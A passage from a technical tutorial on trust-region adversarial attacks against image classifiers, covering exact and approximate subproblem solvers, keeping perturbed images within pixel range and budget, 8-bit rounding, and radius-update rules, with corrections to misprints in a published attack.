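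An ℓ2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, while an ℓ∞ step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full radius Δ. On an image with n pixel values, the ℓ∞ step has a Euclidean length of Δ√n, or about 55Δ on CIFAR-10, so a radius that suits one norm will not suit the other. With cross-entropy, rounding can make the gradient g zero, and neither formula then gives a usable step. An attack should check for this before dividing by ‖g‖.

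### The exact solution in an ℓ2 ball

If H has negative curvature in some direction, the quadratic model is non-convex. Non-convex problems can have many local minima, and usually no method is certain to find the lowest. This one is an exception. Lu proves that a step d inside the region is the best possible if and only if some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

- (H + λI)d = −g, where I is the identity matrix.
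- λ(Δ − ‖d‖) = 0.
- H + λI is positive semidefinite.

The multiplier λ penalizes the length of the step. By the second condition, it is zero unless the step reaches the edge of the region. With λ = 0, the first condition gives Newton's step, which goes to the model's minimum inside the region. At the edge, the first condition becomes g + Hd = −λd. The left side is the model's gradient at the end of the step, and it points straight back to the centre, so the model could fall further only outside the region. Enlarging Δ slightly lowers the best predicted value at a rate of λΔ. For a linear model, H is zero and λ is ‖g‖/Δ, so the step is again −Δg/‖g‖.

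The third condition makes the solution global. Adding ½λ‖d‖² to the model gives a convex function, and the first condition places its minimum at d. For any other step d′,

m(d′) ≥ m(d) + ½λ(‖d‖² − ‖d′‖²)

Either λ is zero, or d reaches the edge of the trust region and so is at least as long as d′. The last term is therefore never negative, and no permitted step does better than d.

Lu also shows that the problem is convex in disguise. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures κ₁ ≤ κ₂ ≤ …. Let yᵢ be the part of the step along qᵢ, and bᵢ the slope in that direction. The ball looks the same in these coordinates, and the model separates into

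m = Σᵢ (bᵢyᵢ + ½κᵢyᵢ²), with Σᵢ yᵢ² ≤ Δ²

Reversing the sign of yᵢ affects only the term bᵢyᵢ, so the best yᵢ has the opposite sign to bᵢ. Only its size is unknown. Writing zᵢ for yᵢ² turns each term into ½κᵢzᵢ − |bᵢ|√zᵢ, which is convex in zᵢ even if κᵢ is negative. (Lu prints the limit on Σzᵢ as Δ, but it should be Δ².)

### Searching for λ

For any λ above −κ₁, the first condition gives a single step, d(λ) = −(H + λI)⁻¹g. Its length satisfies

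‖d(λ)‖² = Σᵢ bᵢ² / (κᵢ + λ)²

The step gets steadily shorter as λ grows. If every curvature is positive and the Newton step fits inside the region, λ is 0 and no further search is needed. Otherwise, the solver raises λ when the step is too long and lowers it when the step is too short, until the step's length equals the radius Δ.

Bisection is enough for this, but Newton's method is faster. Lenders, Kirches and Potschka (2016), in *trlib*, a software library for the trust-region subproblem, use a refinement by Moré and Sorensen. The length grows without limit as λ approaches −κ₁, which makes it awkward to approximate by a straight line. Its reciprocal is much closer to straight, so they look for the λ at which 1/‖d(λ)‖ equals 1/Δ. The update is

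λ ← λ + (‖d‖² / d·w) × (‖d‖ − Δ)/Δ

where w solves (H + λI)w = d. If the search starts from a permitted λ whose step is too long, these updates converge without further safeguards.

The search fails in what optimisers call the hard case. Suppose that κ₁ is negative and g has no component along any direction with that curvature. The length no longer grows without limit near −κ₁, and it may stay below Δ for every λ above that value. The solution then has λ = −κ₁ and an extra term:

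d = −Σ bᵢqᵢ/(κᵢ − κ₁) + μu

The sum runs over the directions with κᵢ > κ₁, u is a unit eigenvector with curvature κ₁, and μ is chosen so that the step has length Δ. Both signs of μ give the same predicted change because the gradient has no component along u.

*The convergence of the Generalized Lanczos Trust-Region Method for the Trust-Region Subproblem* (2019) and *A comparison of eigenvalue-based algorithms and the generalized Lanczos trust-region algorithm* (2021) describe the hard case as rare in practice, but Lenders and colleagues report that it arises frequently when an optimiser solves one subproblem after another. In an attack, the gradient at a natural image is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the eigenvector for κ₁, but it may be nearly so, and rounding can then prevent the search from finding λ. When this happens, Lenders and colleagues set λ to −κ₁ and add the eigenvector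 to the step. A solver that ignores the hard case still returns a permitted step, but its predicted fall is smaller than that of the best step.

Each trial value of λ requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per pixel value. This is practical for a few hundred variables but not for 150,528, so attacks use approximate solvers that need only products of H with a vector. Each product takes at least about as much computation as a gradient.

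### The Cauchy point

The cheapest of these solvers considers only steps straight against the gradient and uses the curvature to decide how far to go. The result is the Cauchy point, d = −μg. If g·Hg is zero or negative, the model keeps falling all the way to the edge, and μ = Δ/‖g‖. If g·Hg is positive, the model has a lowest point along the line, and

μ = min(‖g‖² / g·Hg, Δ/‖g‖)

This takes one Hessian product, Hg. Lu proves that the predicted fall is at least

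½‖g‖ × min(Δ, ‖g‖/‖H‖)

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in absolute value. When the step reaches the edge, the fall is at least ½Δ‖g‖. When it stops earlier, the fall is ½‖g‖⁴/(g·Hg), which is at least ½‖g‖²/‖H‖.

In optimisation, the Cauchy point serves mostly as a minimum standard for other solvers. A standard trust-region method brings the gradient arbitrarily close to zero if every step achieves at least a fixed fraction of the fall that the Cauchy point guarantees, the function is smooth and bounded below, and the model's curvature stays bounded. An attack, however, needs f to fall below zero, which a small gradient does not ensure.

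The step to the Cauchy point has the same direction as the first-order ℓ2 step and is never longer. When it reaches the trust-region boundary, the two steps are identical, and the Hessian-vector product improves only the prediction used in the acceptance ratio.

### Truncated conjugate gradients

The Steihaug-Toint method starts at the Cauchy point and continues in new directions. It is a version of conjugate gradients, a standard way to minimise a bowl-shaped quadratic, with added rules for downward curvature and for the edge of the region. Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, describe it as the time-tested choice. It starts with d = 0 and r = p = −g, where r is the model's downhill direction at d and p is the direction of search. It then repeats these steps:

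1. Compute Hp and the curvature p·Hp.
2. If the curvature is zero or negative, follow p from d to the edge of the region and stop.
3. Otherwise compute α = ‖r‖²/(p·Hp), which leads to the lowest point along p. If d + αp would leave the region, go only as far as the edge and stop.
4. Replace d with d + αp and r with r − αHp. Stop if r is now much shorter than g.
5. Replace p with r + βp, where β is the new ‖r‖² divided by the old one.

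In steps 2 and 3, the distance to the edge is the positive τ for which ‖d + τp‖ = Δ:

τ = [−d·p + √((d·p)² + ‖p‖²(Δ² − ‖d‖²))] / ‖p‖²

Each round takes one Hessian product. The first round gives the Cauchy point and every later round lowers m further, so the method has at least the Cauchy guarantee. Stopping at the edge is reasonable because d grows longer with every round, so the path would not come back into the region. If H is positive definite and the lowest point of m is inside the region, the method is ordinary conjugate gradients and converges to the exact solution exponentially fast.

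The method stops at the first edge point it reaches, although a better one may lie elsewhere on the edge. It also returns no step when g is zero, even if the model curves downward. To address this, Dragomir and colleagues start from a random vector of length about 10⁻⁶ instead of zero. They stop the main search at half the radius and then take one more gradient step on the model, which may use the full radius. This last step guarantees enough progress near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but some direction still leads down. An attack on a smooth network could use the same changes if it stalls at such a point, but they would not help where rounding in the softmax has made both the gradient and the curvature zero.

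### The Lanczos method

Yao and colleagues chose the Lanczos method for their networks with Swish activations. Both Lanczos and truncated conjugate gradients search the Krylov subspace, which contains all combinations of g, Hg, H²g and so on, but Lanczos finds the best step in that space even when it lies on the edge of the trust region.

1. Start with the vector q₁ = g/‖g‖.
2. Multiply the newest vector by H. From the result, subtract the parts along the newest vector and the one before it, then scale what remains to length 1. This is the next vector.
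3. After k products, write the step as d = h₁q₁ + … + hₖqₖ. In these coordinates H becomes a k-by-k matrix T with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it, and h has the same length as d.
4. Minimise ‖g‖h₁ + ½ h·Th over ‖h‖ ≤ Δ, using the search for λ.
5. Stop if (H + λI)d + g is close to zero; otherwise return to step 2.

The small problem takes almost no time to solve, since k is usually far smaller than the number of pixels and most entries of T are zero. The check in step 5 needs no extra product, because the size of the error is |hₖ| times the length of the remainder in step 2 before scaling. The usual implementation, the generalised Lanczos trust-region method, starts with conjugate gradients and switches to the small problem when it finds negative curvature or reaches the edge of the trust region.

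After k products, the Lanczos step gives at least as large a predicted fall as truncated conjugate gradients, because both steps lie in the same space and the Lanczos step is the best one in it. *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems* (2018) reviews and extends results on how fast the remaining error shrinks. In one of these results, the error falls exponentially in k/√C, where C is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of H + λI. A smaller region requires a larger λ, which brings C closer to 1, so a few products are usually enough when Δ is small. Near the hard case, C is very large and the method is slow. In the exact hard case, every vector in the series is perpendicular to the missing direction, and the solver has to restart from a random vector to find it.

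Lanczos also saves work after a rejected step. If only Δ has changed, the vectors and T can be reused to solve the small problem again. Lenders and colleagues rarely needed further Hessian-vector products after doing so. Yao and colleagues' attack never rejects a step, so it does not benefit from this reuse.

The method must either store its vectors or recompute them. A vector for a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 0.6 MB in single precision, so 20 vectors for each of 1,000 images take about 12 GB. Rounding errors also gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other. Lenders and colleagues found that, on some badly scaled problems, the fall predicted by the small problem and the value of m(d) at the resulting step even had opposite signs. Computing m(d) directly takes one more product and detects this error before it affects the acceptance ratio.

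The subproblem is hard to solve because H is large. Yao and colleagues write that it has no closed-form solution because it is non-convex, but minimizing a convex quadratic over a ball generally has none either, since it also requires a search for λ. The paper's equation for the subproblem has a maximum where its algorithm has a minimum. The minimum is correct, because the attack has to reduce the margin.

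### Cross-entropy on a ReLU network

The choice of solver matters most for cross-entropy on a ReLU network, where f = −CE never curves upward. Truncated conjugate gradients starts along −g, where the curvature g·Hg is zero or negative, so it stops at the trust-region boundary. Its step is −Δg/‖g‖, which is also the Cauchy point and the first-order model's step. An attack with either solver therefore takes first-order steps, even though its model is quadratic.

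The exact solution is nevertheless easy to find, because it lies in a very small space. The first optimality condition gives

λd = −(g + Hd)

Since H has no positive curvature, λ can be zero only if g and H are both zero. In every other case d is a multiple of g + Hd. Both g and Hd are combinations of the logit-gradient differences ∇(zⱼ − zₜ), one for each rival class, so d is one too. With c classes, the problem shrinks from thousands of pixels to at most c − 1 dimensions, or nine on CIFAR-10. The attack can solve it as follows:

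1. Compute the matrix J of logit gradients with c backward passes.
2. Turn the c − 1 differences into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and put them in the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Form the small gradient Qᵀg and the small Hessian −(JQ)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)(JQ).
4. Find the eigenvectors of the small Hessian, search for λ, and obtain the short vector h.
5. Take the step d = Qh, which has the same length as h.

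This method gives the global minimum of the model in the ℓ2 ball without any Hessian products through the network, and trying another Δ takes almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, computing J requires 1,000 backward passes and about 0.6 GB per image, so a few Lanczos products take less time and memory. A tester could instead keep only the classes with appreciable probability, but the answer would then be approximate.

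The reduction does not apply to networks with smooth activations, because the curvature of their logits adds directions outside this space.

### Why the ℓ∞ box is harder

With an ℓ2 ball, the attack can rotate its coordinates to match the eigenvectors of H without changing the limit on the step. Rotating an ℓ∞ box tilts its sides, so the limit on each new coordinate depends on the others, and the argument that made the problem convex no longer works.

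Minimising a non-convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for every instance would yield one for every problem in the class NP. This follows from max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Max-cut can be written as the model by assigning each point a pixel, setting g to zero, and setting Hᵢⱼ to 1 if points i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. The model m is then the sum of dᵢdⱼ over all links. It is linear in each dᵢ when the others are fixed, so some best solution has every dᵢ at −Δ or +Δ, and the signs give the two groups. A link between the groups contributes −Δ² and a link within a group contributes +Δ², so minimising m solves max-cut.

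If H has no negative curvature, the box problem is convex and can be solved efficiently. Cross-entropy on a ReLU network has the opposite sign of curvature, but it curves in only a few directions, which limits how many corners of the box could be the best step. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, a computer can check the roughly 6,000 candidate corners with three classes, but with ten classes there are about 4 × 10²³, too many to check.

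Most ℓ∞ attacks drop the curvature and take the sign step. An attack can also keep the sign direction and use curvature only to set the length, as Teymourian and colleagues do in adversarial training. With s = sign(g), the step is d = −αs, where

α = min(Δ, ‖g‖₁ / s·Hs) if s·Hs is positive, and α = Δ otherwise

This step is the ℓ∞ counterpart of the Cauchy point. Computing it takes one Hessian product or one extra gradient, and the predicted fall is at least half of α‖g‖₁. Teymourian and colleagues avoid this extra computation by reusing a gradient from the previous weight update. They also draw each pixel's step length at random, up to the calculated value. On CIFAR-10, the formula gave the maximum length in all but a few early batches. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, it kept adjusting the length, and removing the rule reduced the trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD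 from 45.56% to 17.23%. That result is about training a robust network, so it does not show that the rule makes a stronger attack.

On a fixed ReLU network, the exact curvature of cross-entropy would always give a step of the maximum length. Using a gradient taken some distance away can shorten the step, because that gradient also reflects kinks along the path.

When the model has no upward curvature, an attack can also improve the sign step by repeating

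d ← −Δ sign(g + Hd)

Each repetition lowers m or leaves it unchanged, but the process may end at a corner that isn't the best. Each repetition also requires a product, and with a similar amount of computation the attack could instead move the image and compute a new gradient.

### Choosing a solver

The table lists a reasonable starting choice for each case.

| Function and network | ℓ2 region | ℓ∞ region |
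|---|---|---|
| Margin, ReLU | −Δg/‖g‖, exact for the model | −Δ sign(g), exact for the model |
| Cross-entropy, ReLU, about ten classes | Gradient step, or the reduced problem near a class boundary | Sign step |
| Cross-entropy, ReLU, 1,000 classes | Gradient step, or a few Lanczos products | Sign step |
| Either function, smooth activations | Gradient step, or Lanczos if the budget allows | Sign step, with its length set by curvature |

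The gradient step comes first because a solver that uses k Hessian-vector products takes at least as much compute as k more gradients, and extra first-order steps helped more than curvature in the Swish tests above. A second-order solver makes more sense when the number of steps is limited but the work per step is not, or when first-order steps have stalled on a smooth network.

If a tester uses Lanczos, a loose tolerance is usually enough. Lenders and colleagues note that solutions at the edge of the trust region don't need high accuracy, because precision matters mainly when the optimiser is converging to a minimum inside the region. Most attack steps end at the edge, and the attack rebuilds its model after each accepted step anyway.

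Solving the subproblem more accurately cannot correct a poor model. In Torop and colleagues' one-step attacks on ReLU networks, adding the ordinary Hessian of the softmax probability to the gradient generally helped. But a first-order attack with a gradient averaged over nearby images was stronger in every setting except one on MNIST. On a ReLU network, a tester who can compute extra gradients should try averaging them before using a more exact solver.

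## Keeping the image within its pixel range and budget

The solver's step respects only the trust region. The new image may have to lie in three sets at once:

- the trust region around the current image x, where ‖d‖ ≤ Δ
- the budget ball around the original image x₀, where ‖x + d − x₀‖ ≤ ε, if the test sets a budget
- the box of valid pixel values, where 0 ≤ xᵢ + dᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel

Most attacks compute the step first, then clip the new image to the allowed pixel range and, if there is a budget, pull it back towards the original image. If x is itself within the pixel range and budget, these corrections cannot move the new image out of the trust region. They leave x unchanged and never increase the distance between two images, so the corrected image is no further from x than the uncorrected image was.

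### One interval per pixel in the ℓ∞ norm

In the ℓ∞ norm all three sets are boxes, so their intersection is a box too. Each pixel has an interval lᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ uᵢ, where

lᵢ = max(−Δ, −xᵢ, x₀ᵢ − ε − xᵢ)

uᵢ = min(Δ, 1 − xᵢ, x₀ᵢ + ε − xᵢ)

Suppose a pixel started at 0.95 and is now at 0.97, with a budget of 0.03 and a trust-region radius of 0.02. The next step can lower it by the full radius of 0.02 but raise it by only 0.01, because the budget caps the pixel at 0.98.

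Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that clipping an image to the budget and to the pixel range, in either order, gives the nearest permitted image. A first-order ℓ∞ attack, which uses a linear model, can also solve for its step first and clip it afterwards, and the result is still the best permitted step. This is because clipping −Δ sign(gᵢ) to the permitted interval puts dᵢ at the end where gᵢdᵢ is lowest, and the limits on one pixel don't affect another.

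### Clipping and shrinking in the ℓ2 norm

In the ℓ2 norm, the budget is a ball of radius ε. The usual repair clips the pixels to their valid range and, if the perturbation δ is longer than ε, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. Either order gives a permitted image. Clipping never moves a pixel away from its original value, so it cannot lengthen δ. Shrinking δ keeps each pixel between its original and current values, so it cannot push a pixel out of range.

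Neither order is guaranteed to give the nearest permitted image. Suppose two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.25, and the attack proposes the perturbation (0.4, 0.3). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1.

| Repair | Perturbation | Length | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then shrink | (0.079, 0.237) | 0.250 | 0.327 |
| Shrink, then clip | (0.100, 0.150) | 0.180 | 0.335 |
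| Nearest permitted | (0.100, 0.229) | 0.250 | 0.308 |

Shrinking first leaves more than a quarter of the budget unused here, because it allows for a change in the first pixel that clipping then removes. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first is a much better approximation in practice, and the APGD attack in AutoAttack also clips first.

The exact answer takes little more work. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives it by attaching a multiplier λ to the budget. For a proposed perturbation w, the nearest permitted one has entries

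δᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + λ), clipped to the range from −x₀ᵢ to 1 − x₀ᵢ

If clipping alone brings w within budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, bisection finds the λ that makes the length equal to ε. The search uses only arithmetic on pixel values, with no passes through the network, so there is little reason to avoid it. In the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, two-stage repair works badly enough that *Mind the box* (2021) replaces it with an exact projection based on sorting.

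### Matching the prediction to the clipped step

Clipping changes the step, so the model's prediction for the original step no longer applies. Suppose that g is (−4, −3), Δ is 0.5, and the first pixel is already at its maximum of 1. The solver returns d = (0.4, 0.3) and predicts a fall of 2.5. Clipping leaves (0, 0.3), for which the model predicts a fall of 0.9. If f is linear, the model is exact and f falls by 0.9. Dividing this fall by the old prediction of 2.5 gives a ρ of 0.36, which is low enough for Yao and colleagues' usual settings to shrink the region.

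After clipping, the attack should compute the actual step, d′ = x_new − x, and evaluate the model at that step, m(d′). For a linear model this takes one dot product. For a quadratic model it usually takes one more Hessian product, because the product for the unclipped step doesn't give Hd′. If the attack uses cross-entropy on a ReLU network and has stored the matrix J of logit gradients, it can compute Hd′ without another pass through the network.

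Yao and colleagues' algorithm doesn't make clear whether the acceptance ratio uses the clipped or unclipped step. It calls the solver's step Δx_tmp, clips the image, and then divides by the model's value at Δxʲ. Elsewhere, the paper defines the current image as the original plus the sum of the earlier Δx terms, which would make Δxʲ the clipped step. But the algorithm also uses Δxʲ for the variable in the subproblem, before any clipping. A reimplementation should use the clipped step.

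Even the corrected prediction needs a check on its sign. Clipping a first-order step and then shrinking the perturbation can produce a step that the linear model expects to raise f, although clipping alone cannot, since each product gᵢdᵢ stays at or below zero. Suppose the original pixels are 0.9 and 0.5, the current ones are 1 and 0.7, the budget is about 0.224, and g = (−10, −1). Clipping turns a gradient step of (0.5, 0.05) into (0, 0.05), which takes the perturbation over budget. Shrinking then moves both pixels back towards their original values, and the final step is about (−0.017, 0.008). Because the first pixel is now darker, the model predicts that f will rise by 0.16. If f does rise by 0.16, ρ is 1 and the step looks perfect. The exact projection would have left the current image unchanged.

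An attack should treat a predicted change of zero or more as a failed step and not compute ρ. With a quadratic model, clipping alone can cause this, because a step may rely on two pixels moving together and clipping may stop one of them. The attack can then fall back on a clipped gradient step.

### Putting the limits inside the subproblem

A stricter method gives the solver the pixel limits from the start. This matters most in the ℓ2 norm, where all pixels share one limit on step length. A pixel at its limit still has a gradient, so a solver without the pixel limits uses part of that length on a move that clipping will cancel. In the example with g = (−4, −3), the clipped step has a length of 0.3 out of a possible 0.5. If the blocked pixel's slope were −40, that length would be only 0.037. The attack would appear to stall, and lowering Δ would slow it further.

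For a linear model the exact solution has the same form as the exact projection:

dᵢ = −gᵢ/λ, clipped to the range from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ

Bisection lowers λ until the step has length Δ or every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached its limit. In the example, this gives the step (0, 0.5) and a predicted fall of 1.5 instead of 0.9. An ℓ2 budget adds a second multiplier μ, which changes −gᵢ/λ to −(gᵢ + μ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ))/(λ + μ). The search is then over two numbers but still needs no passes through the network.

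A quadratic model is much harder to minimize within the pixel range. If Δ is large enough for the ball to contain the whole box, only the box constrains the step, and the problem is NP-hard when H has negative curvature. A fast approximation is to freeze the blocked pixels, which are those at 0 with a positive gradient and those at 1 with a negative one. The attack sets their entries to zero in g and in every vector before and after multiplying by H, then runs Lanczos or truncated conjugate gradients on the rest. This adds no Hessian products. Pixels close to a limit may still cross it, so the attack has to clip the result and evaluate m again. It should also choose the frozen pixels again at each new image, because a frozen pixel can become free when its gradient changes sign.

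Some attacks include the limits in a different subproblem. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues include both the pixel bounds and a trust region in their subproblem. They wrote their own solver because general-purpose ones were too slow and unstable. A subproblem that requires the step to land on a linear estimate of the class boundary may have no valid solution. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) handles that case by moving to the corner of the box of allowed pixel values that is closest to the estimated boundary. The trust-region subproblem always has a solution, because a step of zero satisfies every limit.

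### The range in the published attack

Yao and colleagues clip each new image to the range from min(x) to max(x), and they describe the clipping in their FGSM baseline the same way. Their paper introduces x as the input image, so read literally, these limits are the lowest and highest values in that image. However, they may have used the notation loosely for the valid pixel range. The README of *TRAttack*, their code library, does not specify a pixel range.

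The standard clip keeps pixel values within the valid range, here 0 to 1. If an attack clips to the image's own minimum and maximum instead, it searches a smaller set of images. In an image whose values run from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the brightest pixels cannot get brighter, although the valid range would let them rise by 0.3. The attack may then fail or need a larger perturbation than it otherwise would, making the classifier look more robust than it is. In a uniform grey image, the minimum and maximum are equal, so the clip undoes every step. Most photographs contain values near both 0 and 1, so the average effect is probably small, but testers should still clip to the valid range.

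The two readings may give nearly the same limits in some runs. *TRAttack*'s example command for CIFAR-10 loads 1,000 images at a time, and if the code takes the smallest and largest pixel values over the whole batch, they will be close to the limits of the valid range. The ImageNet command loads one image at a time, so the difference would remain.

### Adding a total budget

Yao and colleagues' printed algorithm has no total budget, and the options shown in the *TRAttack* README don't include one. To add an ℓ∞ budget, a tester can replace the usual clipping range for each pixel with the limits max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) and min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε), computed once before the loop begins. For an ℓ2 budget, the exact projection replaces the clip. The attack must apply the clip or projection before it evaluates m and f, so that the predicted and actual changes refer to the same image. The loop also needs a maximum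 number of iterations, because the printed version ends only when the label changes, which may never happen within a budget.

Another option is to run the attack without a budget and count only the successes whose perturbation has length at most ε. Each counted success is genuine, but the test is weaker because the attack may find an adversarial image outside the ε-ball even when one exists inside it.

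### Inputs normalised by channel

Many networks expect normalised inputs instead of values between 0 and 1. The usual ImageNet preprocessing subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values and divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The valid range then differs by channel:

| Channel | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | −1.80 | 2.64 |

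Clipping normalised inputs to the range from 0 to 1 would turn every dark area mid-grey and could change the predicted label without any attack. Using the same limits for every colour channel is also wrong. For example, an upper limit of 2.64 lets red reach 1.09 on the original scale, which no image file can store. The min(x) and max(x) clip shares limits across channels in this way, so it has the same fault if the code applies it to normalised inputs. *TRAttack*'s ImageNet example uses a pretrained PyTorch network of a kind that expects such inputs.

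Normalisation also changes the units of the budget. A tester who applies an ε of 8/255 to normalised inputs allows a real change of only about 1.8/255. For a typical ImageNet photograph, normalisation also roughly doubles the relative perturbation, because it changes the lengths of the image and the perturbation by different factors.

The safest arrangement is to make normalisation the network's first layer and attack images on their original scale. Automatic differentiation then adjusts the gradient for the normalisation. *Adversarial Library*, a maintained collection that includes its own version of the trust-region attack, requires models that accept inputs from 0 to 1. *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, part of a robustness toolkit, converts normalised images back to the 0-to-1 range before attacking them.

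### Rounding to 8-bit values

An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the attack works with real numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Rounding to the nearest level removes any change smaller than half a level, about 0.002. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the pixels changes each value by about 0.0013, so saving the file restores the original exactly. Real perturbations are uneven and usually survive in part, but an attack that stops at the first wrong label has often barely crossed the decision boundary, so rounding can undo the misclassification.

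Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with changes of 0.1 but does matter for their own much smaller perturbations. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. If rounding undoes the attack, they suggest restoring it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. An attack that lowers f rounds up where gᵢ is negative and down where it is positive.

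Rounding can also push the perturbation over budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a whole number of levels, so rounding a permitted image's values up or down keeps it within budget. A budget of 0.031 is slightly less than eight levels, and rounding can exceed it. In the ℓ2 norm, many small roundings away from the original can add up, so the tester has to measure the perturbation again after rounding.

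In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) tested when to round pixel values, using their own attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and an InceptionV3 network. With 100 gradient computations per image, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every iteration. Adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. The attack succeeded on every image in all three cases. They attribute the benefit of frequent rounding to later steps correcting its effects.

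A trust-region attack cannot copy this unchanged. If an ℓ∞ radius is below half a level, rounding cancels the step. The actual change is then zero, and so is ρ if the attack divides by the change predicted for the unrounded step. The attack then shrinks the region, so every later step vanishes as well. The example commands for *TRAttack* set the radius to 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for ImageNet, both small enough for this to happen. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by lengthening steps that rounding would cancel. A simpler solution here is to keep the unrounded image for the loop, classify a rounded copy after each step, and stop only when that copy is misclassified and within budget.

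## Accepting the step and resizing the region

After clipping, the attack runs the classifier on the new image and computes the acceptance ratio of actual to predicted change:

ρ = [f(x + d) − f(x)] / m(d)

Here d is the clipped step. The attack only tries steps with a negative m(d), so ρ is positive if f falls and negative if f rises. Optimisation papers usually write both changes as decreases, which gives the same ratio.

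### Reading the ratio

A ratio ρ near 1 means the model predicted the change in f well. If ρ is well below 1, f fell by much less than predicted. *An Additively Preconditioned Trust Region Strategy for Machine Learning* (Cruz Alegría, Çapriqi and colleagues, 2025), which is about training networks rather than attacking them, calls such a model over-optimistic.

If ρ is above 1, f fell by more than the model predicted. Most rules treat the step as a success and enlarge the region, because the error helped the attack. That is reasonable when ρ is 1.2, but a value of 250, as in the cross-entropy example above, means the model captured almost none of the change. A tester who sees such values should switch to the margin before adjusting any thresholds.

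The ratio ρ measures how accurately the model predicted the change in f at a single point, not the size of that change. A step that lowers f by only 0.000001 has a ρ of 1 if the model predicted exactly that decrease. An attack's log should therefore record f and Δ as well as ρ.

### The standard rule

With typical thresholds, a standard trust-region method applies this rule:

1. If ρ is below 0.1, stay at x. Otherwise move to x + d.
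2. If ρ is below 0.25, halve Δ.
3. If ρ is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region, double Δ, up to a maximum.
4. In all other cases, leave Δ alone.

Some versions use only two thresholds. Cruz Alegría and colleagues reject the step and shrink the region when the ratio is below the lower threshold, accept the step and enlarge the region when it is above the upper one, and accept the step without resizing the region when it is in between.

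The condition about the edge applies mainly to quadratic models. If the solver stopped inside the region, the radius did not limit the step, and a good prediction is not evidence about longer steps. When an interior step fails, halving the radius may not change the step. Suppose d has length 0.1 and Δ is 1. After Δ is halved to 0.5, d is still the best step in the region, so the attack tries it again and gets the same result. Setting the new radius to half the length of d avoids these wasted attempts. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, call rules that use the length of the actual step "step-driven".

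A rejected step requires one forward pass. The image has not changed, so the gradient is still valid, and the attack only has to solve the subproblem again with a smaller Δ. An accepted step also requires a backward pass at the new image. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which is a common rule of thumb, a rejected step takes about a third as long as an accepted one. Code that processes images in batches can easily lose this advantage by recomputing the gradient for every image whenever any of them changes.

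Before rejecting an image, the attack should check the label the classifier gives it. The margin f involves only the true class and one rival, so f can rise while some other class overtakes the true one. Without the check, the attack can discard an image that the classifier already gets wrong. The forward pass has already produced all the logits, so the check adds almost no computation.

### The rule in the published attack

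Yao and colleagues multiply the radius by a factor η > 1 if ρ exceeds 0.9 and divide it by η if ρ is below 0.5. They keep the radius between set upper and lower limits. The table compares this rule with the standard one for a step that reaches the edge of the region and has a predicted fall of 2.0.

| Actual change in f | ρ | Standard rule | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 1.5 | Move, enlarge | Move, enlarge |
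| −1.9 | 0.95 | Move, enlarge | Move, enlarge |
| −1.6 | 0.8 | Move, enlarge | Move, keep Δ |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | Move, keep Δ | Move, shrink |
| −0.3 | 0.15 | Move, shrink | Move, shrink |
| +0.5 | −0.25 | Stay, shrink | Move, shrink |

Their thresholds are stricter than the usual ones, so their region grows less readily and shrinks sooner. The more important difference is in the last row. Inside the loop of the printed algorithm, the order of operations is:

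1. Solve the subproblem.
2. Set the next image to the clipped sum of the current image and the step.
3. Compute ρ.
4. Choose the next radius.
5. Increase the iteration counter and return to the start.

By the time the algorithm computes ρ, it has already replaced the image, and no later line restores the old one.

The algorithm in the 2018 preprint also contains two misprints. The first is in the numerator of ρ, which subtracts the new image's margin from itself. Read literally, it makes ρ zero at every step. The second term should be the margin of the current image, as in the formula that Yao and colleagues give in their text. The second misprint sets the reduced radius to the smaller of Δ/η and the lower limit, so the limit acts as a ceiling. It should be the larger of the two. With t for the true class and i for the rival, the corrected lines are:

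ρ = {[zₜ(x_new) − zᵢ(x_new)] − [zₜ(x) − zᵢ(x)]} / m(d)

- If ρ > 0.9, the new Δ is min(ηΔ, Δ_max).
- If ρ < 0.5, the new Δ is max(Δ/η, Δ_min).
- Otherwise Δ stays the same.

Code that copied both misprints would barely change the image. Since ρ is always zero, the radius drops to Δ_min or below after the first step and is divided by η after each later step. If η is 2, the initial radius is 0.01 and Δ_min is 0.001, the steps add up to at most 0.012. The loop would run forever on any image that needs a larger change.

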